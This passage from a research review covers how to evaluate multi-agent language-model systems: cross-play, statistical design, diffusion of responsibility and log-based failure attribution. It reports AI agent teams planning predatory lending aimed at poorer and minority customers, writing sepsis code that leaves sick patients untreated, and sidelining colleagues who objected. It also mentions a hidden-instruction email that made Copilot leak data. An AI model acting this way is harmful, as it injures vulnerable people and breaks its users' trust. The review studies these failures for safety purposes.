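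*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It scores the tested agents by their average reward and excludes the background players from the score. In *resident* mode, the tested agents are the majority, which tests whether their way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar players are present. In *visitor* mode, they are the minority and must adapt to how the others behave. An agent that does well as a resident and badly as a visitor probably depends on partners like itself. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest tracking the background players' rewards, which would show when an agent succeeds at its partners' expense.

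The Concordia contest applied the same design to language-model agents in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five text-based settings, including haggling over prices and collective action by workers. Contestants wrote only the code around the model, such as its memory, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. The organisers ranked the agents in scenarios the contestants had not seen, and the top five then played with one another. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled where they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

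Smith and colleagues argue that controlled changes to the population let them assign credit to the tested agent. This works for an average over many partners, but a single swap is ambiguous. Suppose agent i works with partner j, and write their score as

sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the average over all pairs, aᵢ is what agent i adds whoever its partner is, bⱼ is what partner j adds whichever agent it works with, and gᵢⱼ is what remains for that pairing. Replacing partner 1 with partner 2 changes agent i's score by (b₂ − b₁) + (gᵢ₂ − gᵢ₁). The new partner may be better with every agent, or it may suit only agent i. The evaluator has to make the same swap with at least one other agent to find out which.

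Researchers now often test every pairing of agents, a method called cross-play. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) used it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-minis scored in between, as expected if the pairing term g is small. This result is preliminary and covers one pair of models. Older reinforcement-learning agents scored far lower with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves (self-play), which implies a large g.

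A language-model agent's performance can depend on its partner. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested each agent both as the main player and as the partner. One agent, TALENTS, had the best average score in both positions on both game layouts, so it seems to be a good partner in general. But scores varied substantially between individual pairings, which a ranking by average score would hide. For example, an agent that did well with TALENTS on one layout did less well there with another partner.

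A cross-play table also covers only the partners its designers chose. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether the resulting rankings hold with human partners. It describes a planned study in which 100 people will play a game alone and with each of four types of agent. The analysis gives each person their own baseline, so that an agent doesn't look good merely because its partners were skilled.

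### Removing one relation

Few security evaluations make the comparisons described in the first section. Among the 44 that Yang and colleagues audited, 21 studied an effect that could also occur with a single agent, but only six of those compared the team with a single agent. In 36 evaluations, including some of those 21, at least one effect had no meaningful single-agent version, so the right test was to keep the team and vary the relation, which 12 did. Evaluations that lacked the relevant comparison may well have found real failures, but their results can't show that interaction caused them.

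The relation to remove can be a message channel or a shared source of information. The MESA method, for example, deletes or masks individual links between agents. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested shared information by having 16 agents each send one job to either of two servers. Server A could finish six jobs per round and server B two. In one condition, all the agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In the other, the researchers hid these counts.

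Seeing the counts made the agents move together. In all 12 groups with the counts visible, all 16 agents, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, chose A first. The ten that A turned away all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. With the counts hidden, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

The same counts were useful when server A had just recovered from a failure but an out-of-date status report still listed it as down. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 74.0% of their deadlines with the counts hidden and 19.8% with them visible, because a completed job at A showed that it was working again. Removing a relation therefore shows its effect only in the environment tested, and that effect may reverse in another.

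Adding or removing text also changes the length of an agent's instructions, which could affect its behaviour regardless of the content. Ezaki and colleagues controlled for this by comparing a 69-word description of how server A might recover with a 73-word reminder of rules the agents already had. In Luna groups that could see the counts, the missed-deadline rate was 60.9% with neither text, 51.6% with the reminder and 6.8% with the description, so added length alone explains little of the improvement.

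Yang and colleagues advise changing one feature of a system at a time where possible and reporting any others that had to change with it. For instance, switching from a chain of agents to a central manager may also change what each agent sees, which agents hold permissions and which agents check the work.

### Regrouping the same inputs

All the comparisons so far change what at least one agent sees or which agents it works with, so they can alter individual behaviour as well as the group's. Ezaki and colleagues avoided this, and their experiment isolates an interaction effect more cleanly than the other studies here.

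They scripted the opening rounds so that every group reached its last round in the same position. Nine jobs remained, server A had recovered, and each agent saw a record that A had just finished a job. The agents could not see one another's choices. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If all nine agents choose A, the group completes 6 + 0 = 6 jobs. If seven choose A and two choose B, it completes 6 + 2 = 8, the maximum. If one chooses A and eight choose B, it completes 1 + 2 = 3. Choosing A is sensible for a single agent that knows only that A works, but when every agent does so, the group leaves B unused.

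The researchers then showed each agent a random number between 0 and 1, without saying what it was for. All nine members of a group saw the same number in one condition and nine different numbers in the other. Each condition had 24 groups and used the same 24 numbers, with each number shown to nine agents. The two sets of 216 prompts were therefore identical, and the conditions differed only in how the agents were grouped.

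| Model | Chose A (of 216), same number | Chose A, different numbers | Jobs completed, same number | Jobs completed, different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 160 | 158 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 142 | 144 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 | 216 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 216 | 212 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol agents chose A at nearly the same rate in both conditions (74% and 73%), yet groups with different numbers completed about two more jobs (95% interval 1.50 to 2.79). For Gemini, the difference was 1.75 jobs (95% interval 1.08 to 2.46). An evaluator who recorded only individual choices would have concluded that the arrangement of the numbers made no difference.

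The individual choice rate was close to ideal. If nine agents choose independently, their best strategy is to pick A with a probability of about 74%, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. The Sol groups with a shared number fell far short of that average because members of the same group tended to make the same choice. In 17 of the 24 groups, all nine agents chose A and completed six jobs. The other seven groups sent an average of one request to A and eight to B, and completed three jobs on average. The overall mean is (17 × 6 + 7 × 3) / 24 = 5.125, the figure in the table before rounding.

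The shared number made the agents act alike, which caused a loss because the servers had limited capacity. Agents can therefore produce an interaction effect without talking to or even knowing about one another.

The method can detect an interaction only if the rearranged inputs affect what agents do. Haiku agents ignored the number and all chose A, so every group lost two jobs in both conditions. Haiku's unchanged score is therefore not evidence that Haiku teams are free of the problem.

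Unanimity is also harmless in some environments. A can finish six jobs in a round, so it can finish them all if only six are left instead of nine, or if nine are left and there are two rounds to do them in. Ezaki and colleagues ran both versions, and Haiku agents again all chose A, this time with no avoidable losses. Whether the same behaviour causes a failure depends on capacity and deadlines, so it is worth changing the environment as well as the agents before blaming either.

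### How many runs a comparison needs

Group experiments need more runs than most people expect. Take the invented pair of agents from the first section, where the four failure rates were 5%, 7%, 8% and 40% and the interaction contrast was 30 points. Each rate p measured over n independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of all four cells add up. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error of the contrast is

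√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93 + 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 100] ≈ 0.065.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 13 points either way, or roughly 17 to 43 points. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. An interval of 5 points either way would need about 655 runs per cell, or 2,620 in all.

Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of 10 points instead of 30, with the other three rates unchanged, an evaluator would need about 270 runs per cell. The average effect of putting in agent A is half the sum of A's effects with each partner, so its standard error is half that of the contrast. Measuring how much A harms teams on average therefore takes a quarter as many runs as measuring, with the same precision, how much that harm depends on the partner.

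These calculations assume independent runs, so it matters what counts as one observation. In the experiment with random numbers, 24 groups of nine agents made 216 choices, but each group produced only one total of completed jobs. Ezaki and colleagues therefore treated each group as one observation. Treating the agents as 216 separate observations would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

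Repeated runs of one scenario raise a similar problem. The token-budget task has 25 scenarios, normally with 20 runs of each, or 500 runs per configuration. If runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the formula from the first section would make the 500 runs equivalent to 500 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 75 independent runs. Paliskara and colleagues say that their intervals apply to the scenarios they tested. Counting scenarios instead of runs helps show whether a result would carry over to new scenarios. The coordinator beat the talking team in all 22 usable budget scenarios with Opus 5 and in 20 of 25 with Sonnet 5. If the two arrangements were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The merge queue has only three scenarios, so even winning all three would be weak evidence.

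Missing runs can bias a comparison if they are more common in one condition than in another. In the budget task, the researchers excluded 101 of 500 talking-team runs with Opus 5 because of errors at the model's provider, but no coordinator runs. Busy teams make more calls, so they have more chances to hit an error. Teams in which more agents took part also tended to score higher, so the exclusions could have made the talking teams look somewhat worse than they were.

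Results from earlier runs are a poor substitute for a fresh control group, even when the prompt is identical. Ezaki and colleagues ran one condition four times during October 2026, and the share of Luna agents choosing server A ranged from 27% to 52%. Over the same four batches, the effect of telling agents about a completed job at A ranged from a gain of 1.83 jobs to a loss of 0.25. An evaluator should run all the conditions in a comparison during the same period, ideally in mixed order, so that any change in the model or its provider affects them equally.

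### Choosing the scale in advance

As the first section noted, whether two agents interact can depend on whether their separate effects are assumed to add or multiply, and more runs can't settle which assumption to use. Suppose a reference pair of agents fails in 5% of runs. Swapping in agent B alone raises the failure rate to 10%, swapping in agent A alone raises it to 20%, and using A and B together raises it to 40%. That 40% shows an interaction if the separate effects are assumed to add, which would give 25%, but not if they are assumed to multiply, which would give 40%.

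| If there is no interaction | Predicted failure rate for A and B | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Increases in the failure rate add | 5 + 5 + 15 = 25% | 40% |
| Failure rates multiply | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40% | 40% |
| Odds of failure multiply | 34.5% | 40% |
| Success rates multiply | 24.2% | 40% |

The pair has 15 points of unexplained failures on the additive scale and none on the multiplicative scale. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) and gives a result in between. When software reports "no significant interaction", it may therefore be using a different scale from the one the evaluator meant to test.

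The additive scale is usually more useful, but multiplying success rates is better suited to asking how failures arise. If each agent introduces bugs independently and any bug ruins the run, the pair succeeds only when neither agent's bugs appear. The predicted success rate is 0.90 × 0.80 / 0.95 = 75.8%, which means a failure rate of 24.2%. An observed failure rate of 40% would be evidence against the assumption that the bugs are independent.

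In the clinic example, the conclusion depends on the scale. The new instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate by 24.8 points. The coordinator started at 84.3% and could have gained at most 15.7 points, so the instructions were bound to help the team more on an additive scale. But they also cut the team's failure rate from 29.5% to 4.7%, a factor of about 6.3. If they had cut the coordinator's failure rate by the same factor, from 15.7% to 2.5%, they would have worked equally well for both on a scale that compares failure rates by ratio. An evaluator who picks the scale after seeing the results can often get the more convenient answer, so it is best to choose the scale beforehand and publish the rates for all four cells so that readers can calculate the results on other scales.

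## Why a team can behave worse than the same model alone

A controlled comparison can show that a team does worse than the same model working alone, but finding the reason takes further work. One study found that teams of agents acted less ethically than a single agent in exchange for more profit. A second study, which shares four authors with the first, looked for the cause.

### More profit, less ethics

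*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.1 working alone with teams of agents running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, the agents act as consultants who write a proposal for a client, and each request tempts them towards something that a US federal agency has punished in real life. The other two are software projects in which a business goal conflicts with a safety goal.

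In one consulting task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who refinance their loans or pay late. A single agent refused to target these people and proposed financial education instead. A team proposed finding customers through zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team averaged 0.8 and 0.35, according to a blog post about the work by Shen and colleagues.

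Seven language models from different companies acted as judges, rating the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, and Shen and colleagues averaged the ratings. They adapted the criteria from Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Across the ten consulting tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the teams. Some of that gap came from refusals, which get close to full marks for ethics. Teams refused less often because when one agent objected, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, or about 78% of the original. Excluding refusals could skew the comparison by leaving the single agent with only the milder requests, but the gap also appears within individual tasks. On a plan to sell painkillers, for example, the single agent scored 5.16 and the teams 3.42.

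The judges might also have been rewarding cautious wording. To check, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out, without knowing which system wrote each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agent 0.72 and the teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the judges. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how well two people would agree, and the correlation between human and judge rankings was a moderate 0.57. Still, the gap clearly doesn't depend on using language models as judges.

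How far a team scores below a single agent on ethics depends on which model the agents run. The table shows these gaps on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task but stayed the same on the third, because the single agent and the team improved equally. Sonnet 4's gaps were about as large as Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 had no gap overall, but its single agents already scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to format their emails correctly, so their results are weak evidence about ethics either way.

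Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies and contact lists, and found that neither size nor structure had much effect on the scores. This suggests that teams behave worse because of something most of them share, such as dividing up the work. The transcripts support this explanation, since agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web, mostly didn't.

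However, a low ethics score doesn't always mean that a team chose profit. In one run of the news project, the team's documentation listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but a different agent wrote ranking code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Of the 50 articles the code recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The code would have been sensible for a moderation queue, where the worst articles should come first, so the cause may have been a misunderstanding between agents.

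### Two goals that no program can meet

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied the two software tasks in more detail with five Claude models. In the sepsis task, the agents write a program that reads hospital records and decides whether to treat each patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, sending a patient home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

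No program can do both. The test set has 100 patients, of whom 28 have sepsis. If the program treats n patients, the average cost in dollars is

[4,000n + 500(100 − n)] / 100 = 500 + 35n.

The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs $1,445 on average even if the program never treats anyone unnecessarily. Staying within $1,000 means treating at most 14, so at least half of the sepsis patients go untreated. The agents know both goals and have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

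In one condition, a single agent writes the whole program. In the other, a manager agent splits the job into eight modules and gives each to a different coder. The coders share their files but can't message one another. The news task has the same set-up, but the program picks 50 articles from a pool of 90. Half of the pool is misinformation, which tends to get more views. The safety score for this task is the share of the 50 chosen articles that are genuine. The table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

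| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest gap on the news task and the largest on the sepsis task. An evaluator who had tested only one of these tasks would have ranked it either first or last for safety in a team.

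### Nobody's job

Srinivasan and colleagues tested *diffusion of responsibility* as an explanation. This is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it instead. The term comes from psychological research on the bystander effect, in which a witness to an emergency is less likely to help when other people are present. Even in humans, diffusion of responsibility is only one possible cause of the effect. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) points out that fear of embarrassment fits much of the data equally well.

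Srinivasan and colleagues define it for AI agents purely by behaviour: an agent that would prevent a harm when working alone fails to do so in a team. In the sepsis task, this can happen in two ways. If each coder works on only one module, perhaps nobody runs the finished program and notices that it sends sick patients home. Or a coder might notice but do nothing because the fault is in someone else's module.

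Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run and answered three questions. Did any agent test the finished program on real data? Did any agent see it harm patients? If so, did any agent try to fix it? Each "yes" needed a supporting quotation. With Mythos Preview, each of the three behaviors was less common in teams than with a single agent, even though a team had nine agents and only one of them had to do it for a "yes".

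The next step was to test whether these behaviours could explain the gap in safety scores. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In an example from *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, a health programme improves people's diets by changing what they see as normal to eat. If that were the only way it worked, people with the same view of what is normal would eat equally well whether or not they had taken part.

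Srinivasan and colleagues applied this logic to 1,054 sepsis runs. They first estimated how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, adjusting for the model, and then added the three behaviours to the regression one at a time. If the behaviours explain an arrangement's advantage, that advantage should shrink towards zero as they are added, from left to right.

| Advantage over the ordinary team | Before adding behaviours | Plus testing | Plus finding harm | Plus trying to fix it | Share accounted for |
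|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.168 | 0.039 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.099 | 0.032 | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 0.264 | 0.197 | 0.182 | 0.064 | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 0.152 | 0.153 | 0.154 | 0.144 | 6% |
| Team with lead and document | 0.318 | 0.255 | 0.242 | 0.120 | 62% |

On average across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. The advantage was 18.4 points between runs that were alike in whether anyone tested the program, and 3.9 points, which could be chance, between runs that were alike in all three behaviours. The three behaviours therefore account for 20.2 of the 24.1 points, or 84% of the advantage. The 95% interval for those 20.2 points runs from 10.8 to 29.5, so the true share could be under half or the whole gap.

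Most of the shrinkage comes from the last behaviour. In the full regression, trying to fix the program is associated with a safety score 0.358 higher. If single agents tried to fix it 50 percentage points more often than teams did (an invented figure), that alone would account for 0.358 × 0.5 = 0.179 of the gap. Finding harm is associated with a score 0.176 lower when the other behaviours are equal, which makes sense because an agent can find harm only if the program is causing some.

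The safety document doesn't fit the pattern. Before dividing up the work, the manager writes down what safety requires of the whole system and gives every coder a copy. Teams with the document did 0.152 better than ordinary teams, but they didn't test the program or find harm more often, and 0.144 of the gain remained after the analysis accounted for the behaviours. The document must work in some other way, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it makes the coders more cautious as they write their modules. A coder might, for example, tell the program to treat a patient when in doubt.

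With Mythos Preview, the document alone raised the score by 0.535, closing most of the 0.595 gap. A remedy can therefore nearly close a gap without changing the behaviours that seem to cause it, so its success is weak evidence about the cause unless somebody also checks how it worked.

### What the remedies reveal

Review, the most obvious remedy, didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A possible reason is that a reviewer still handles one module at a time. Shen and colleagues' software teams already had peer approval, and their reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. More checks are therefore not enough if they all have the same narrow scope.

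Adding a group chat raised Mythos Preview's safety score by 0.542 and Opus 4.7's by 0.159, but did not improve Opus 4.6's. Nobody in the chat is assigned responsibility for safety, so the Mythos agents apparently worked out for themselves who should deal with problems once they could talk. Lack of communication was therefore part of the reason Mythos Preview teams behaved worse, but it can't be the whole reason for Opus 4.6.

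The most informative comparison is between two ways of assigning responsibility. When the instructions made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and for fixing problems in any module, teams still did worse than a single agent. When the manager instead made one coder the safety lead, with the same responsibility and the same freedom to edit any file, teams did slightly better on average than a single agent. Diffusion of responsibility predicts this result, whereas if the coders had only lacked permission to act, or hadn't known that safety mattered, telling all of them should have worked at least as well as telling one.

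Another possible explanation is that being safety lead is a job in itself, while general responsibility is an extra line in the instructions for a different job. To test this, an evaluator could assign one coder to run the finished program on the training data and report the results, without mentioning safety or responsibility. If that closed the gap, the explanation would be that the team had lacked a test.

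In a third version, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do. This failed too, probably because reporting helps only after an agent has noticed a problem. On average, agents found harm in only 27% of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task.

Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable remedy. Its gain of 0.318 is smaller than the sum of the two separate gains (0.416), but that may be because the score can't go above 1, which 31% of the sepsis runs reached. With Mythos Preview, the combined remedy raised the score by 0.842, so given that limit, the ordinary team must have averaged less than 0.16. The single agent scored 0.595 higher than the ordinary team, so it averaged at most about 0.75, which is far safer than the team but still well short of the 95% target. A perfect score isn't necessarily a good result, since a program can get one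 by treating all 100 patients at $4,000 each.

The remedies also worked in the consulting tasks. Opus 4.1 teams with an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command did better than the single agent, and adding a document improved the teams further.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical proof. It defines responsibility as diffuse when several agents could each have prevented an outcome. Two decision-makers can avoid this only if one of them decides alone, and a larger group can avoid it only by choosing one member to decide. But the theorem is about who *could* have prevented a harm, so it doesn't predict whether language models will test their code.

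### Weak points in the explanation

The 84% figure is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned runs to arrangements at random, so they can say that working in a team *caused* the lower scores. But they couldn't randomize testing or fixing, because the agents made those decisions themselves. If the manager happens to write an unusually careful plan in some runs, the coders may both test more and write more cautious modules, and the analysis will attribute some of the effect of that caution to testing. Srinivasan and colleagues say themselves that these shares aren't causal.

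Medical researchers have the same problem. *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* recommends a sensitivity analysis, which can show how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. Randomising the intermediate step is better, and although this is rarely possible with patients, it is possible with software agents. The harness could run the finished program in a random half of the team runs and show all the agents the results. If diffusion works mainly by stopping agents from finding problems, those teams should improve a lot. If the agents see the harm and still leave it alone, their failure is in acting on problems rather than finding them.

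The labels are also a weak point. Before reading each transcript, Sonnet 4.6 received the number of sepsis cases the program had missed. This may have made it more likely to label a run that ended badly as one where nobody had really tried to fix anything, which would inflate the link between fixing and safety. A review of medical trials, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found that trials probably exaggerate benefits when the people assessing outcomes know who received the treatment. Requiring quotations reduces the risk, but hiding the results from the labeller would be a better safeguard and would be easy to do with the existing transcripts.

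The explanation also works much less well on the news task. There, including the three behaviours in the analysis reduced the single agent's advantage only from 0.124 to 0.104, a 16% drop that could be due to chance. A safety lead alone gained just 0.015. Small samples don't explain this weaker result, because the estimates are more precise than on the sepsis task. Agents found harm in only about 7% of ordinary team runs, and never with Mythos Preview. Most of the gap on this task must have some other cause.

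One possible reason is that information never reaches the agent that needs it. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options and split the facts among the agents so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups did worse even though no agent neglected a duty, so a gap between a team and a single agent is not evidence of diffused responsibility until someone has looked at what the agents did.

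Finally, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and model families may differ. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that simulated colleagues had agreed on a wrong answer. With two such colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. Despite its title, the paper tests conformity rather than neglected duties, but it gives reason not to assume that GPT or Gemini teams would fail in the same way or respond to the same remedies.

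### Disposition, interaction or design

Even if diffusion of responsibility explains most of the sepsis gap, it is still unclear what kind of cause it is. A coding agent that finishes its module and ignores the rest of the program could be showing an individual disposition, reacting to the presence of other agents, or correctly following a badly designed process.

The experiment can't separate a disposition from a reaction to other agents, because it changed two things at once. The single agent worked alone and was responsible for the whole program, while each coder worked with other agents and was responsible for one module. The experiment lacked a condition in which an agent worked alone but received the eight module tasks one by one, in the same wording the coders saw. If that agent also left the finished program untested, the narrow assignment would be enough to cause the failure without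 any interaction. If it tested the program, the presence of other agents would matter.

Telling all the coders to look after the whole system widened their assignment but didn't close the gap, which suggests that the presence of other agents matters. However, *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes language-model agents that accepted responsibility nearly 100% of the time in groups of two, three and six. Two variants accepted responsibility less often as the group grew, though the drop was statistically significant only in the one made to imitate people. The original agents had no narrow assignments, so the presence of other agents may not be enough on its own to make an agent hold back.

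Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that, according to OpenAI, agents defer to other agents because they were trained to work under an orchestrator. He also distinguishes two meanings of "the group made it worse". Contact with the group may change how each agent behaves, or the group may do worse than its members would alone even though none of them has changed. A coding agent that always sticks to its assignment would be an example of the second.

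The team's design is also a cause, since adding a safety lead removes most of the sepsis failures without changing the model. But it isn't the only cause, because Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap on the sepsis task with the same design. As with the agents that received contradictory orders in the first section, changing either the model or the set-up would have changed the outcome.

Fixing the team's design usually makes more sense than changing the individual agents. Users often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that agents that go beyond it can cause harm. An agent trained to repair anything that looks wrong might rewrite another agent's correct code. Appointing a safety lead avoids this by giving one agent explicit permission to intervene.

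Some projects can do without a lead because software checks the whole result. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers, who were told to expect work from the lead. The team reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It divided the work as the sepsis team did, on a much larger scale, but a proof checker verified the final theorem as well as the intermediate steps. In the sepsis team, eight modules could each work as specified and still produce a program that sends dying patients home.

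## Finding the responsible agent and step from the log

Comparing configurations, as in the last two sections, can show why a system tends to fail, but it takes hundreds of runs. A developer with a single failed run wants to know which agent went wrong and when. Failure attribution means naming the agent, step or relation that caused a failure. Of the ways to attempt this, reading the run's log takes the fewest resources.

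### What the log has to contain

A log of the agents' outputs is often not enough to identify what caused a failure. If a coding agent leaves out a requirement, its code looks the same whether the agent overlooked the requirement or the harness never passed it on. Only a record of what the agent had in its context can show which happened.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much such records help. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs: 176 from two multi-agent systems and 44 from a single coding agent whose modules count as separate components. Software between the agents and their models copied every request and reply, so nobody had to modify the agents. Experts labelled the responsible component and step in each run. A language model, called the judge, then read the log with parts of the record hidden and tried to identify the same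 component and step.

| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report the gain in step accuracy as 76%, a relative figure that equals 13 percentage points in absolute terms. Even with the full record, the judge picked the wrong step in 70% of runs. It still did much better than guessing, since the multi-agent runs have 25.1 candidate steps on average, according to *ReCast* (2026).

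*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators need after an agent has caused harm. The list overlaps heavily with what TraceElephant records, and adds each tool's state before and after use, timestamps, and a history of changes to the system. For a team of agents, each kind of record helps distinguish two explanations for a failure.

| What to record | What it helps to tell apart |
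|---|---|
| Messages, as sent and as received | A bad message, or a good one that the harness cut short |
| Each agent's full context at every step | Information the agent ignored, or never had |
| Tool calls with raw results and errors | A faulty tool, or a correct result that the agent misread |
| Shared files and calendars before and after each change | An agent's own mistake, or one it took over from another agent's edit |
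| Versions and settings of models, instructions and harness | A long-standing flaw, or one that arrived with an update |
| Time of every action | A warning the agent ignored, or one that came too late |

Timing matters most when agents work in parallel. The agents in TraceElephant take turns, so step numbers are enough to order their actions. When hundreds of agents write to one project, as at Cursor, step numbers would not show whether an agent could have seen another agent's change before acting.

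Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep the reasoning that models write before they act. This reasoning can reveal a false assumption directly, but it does not always accurately describe how the model reached its decision, so an investigator should treat it as one piece of evidence among others.

### When nobody holds the whole log

The complete record may not exist in any one place. The developer has the model's reasoning and the system's documentation, while a user may be the only person who knows which accounts and permissions the agent had. When several companies' agents hand work to one another, as in the liability case in the first section, each company may have its own agent's inputs but only the other agents' outputs. It is then in roughly the same position, when it examines those other agents, as the judge that saw no inputs.

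Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Public reports describe the attack, but not what the model read and wrote during it. Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

Logs also expire. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. It had agreed with some customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer for agents that can do more damage, such as those that can make purchases. They found no secure system for sharing such data between organisations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still calls incident analysis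 in AI safety "nascent".

In the meantime, companies whose agents work together could take the simpler step of giving each task a shared identifier and logging every message at both ends. If the two copies of a message differ, the fault lies in the transfer, and the companies can establish that without disclosing their agents' private contexts.

### Sorting failures by type

A log can show what kind of failure occurred even when it is hard to say who caused it. The best-known scheme for this is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They developed it by reading 150 logs, and it has 14 types of failure in three groups:

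- *System design issues* include agents that disobey their role, repeat finished steps or don't know when to stop.
- *Inter-agent misalignment* includes withholding information, ignoring a colleague's input and failing to ask for clarification.
- *Task verification* covers stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all.

Expert annotators agreed closely on the types, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because they had refined the definitions together beforehand, this shows that trained people can apply the finished scheme consistently, but not that newcomers would. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to label a larger collection of more than 1,600 logs from seven systems.

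They also tried to fix the failures they found. ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, initially succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Clearer role instructions raised this to 11 (34.4%), and a new workflow raised it to 13 (40.6%). With so few tasks, chance could account for the gains. Even if the gains are real, ChatDev still failed most of the tasks, which suggests that the failure types are more useful for finding weaknesses than for choosing fixes.

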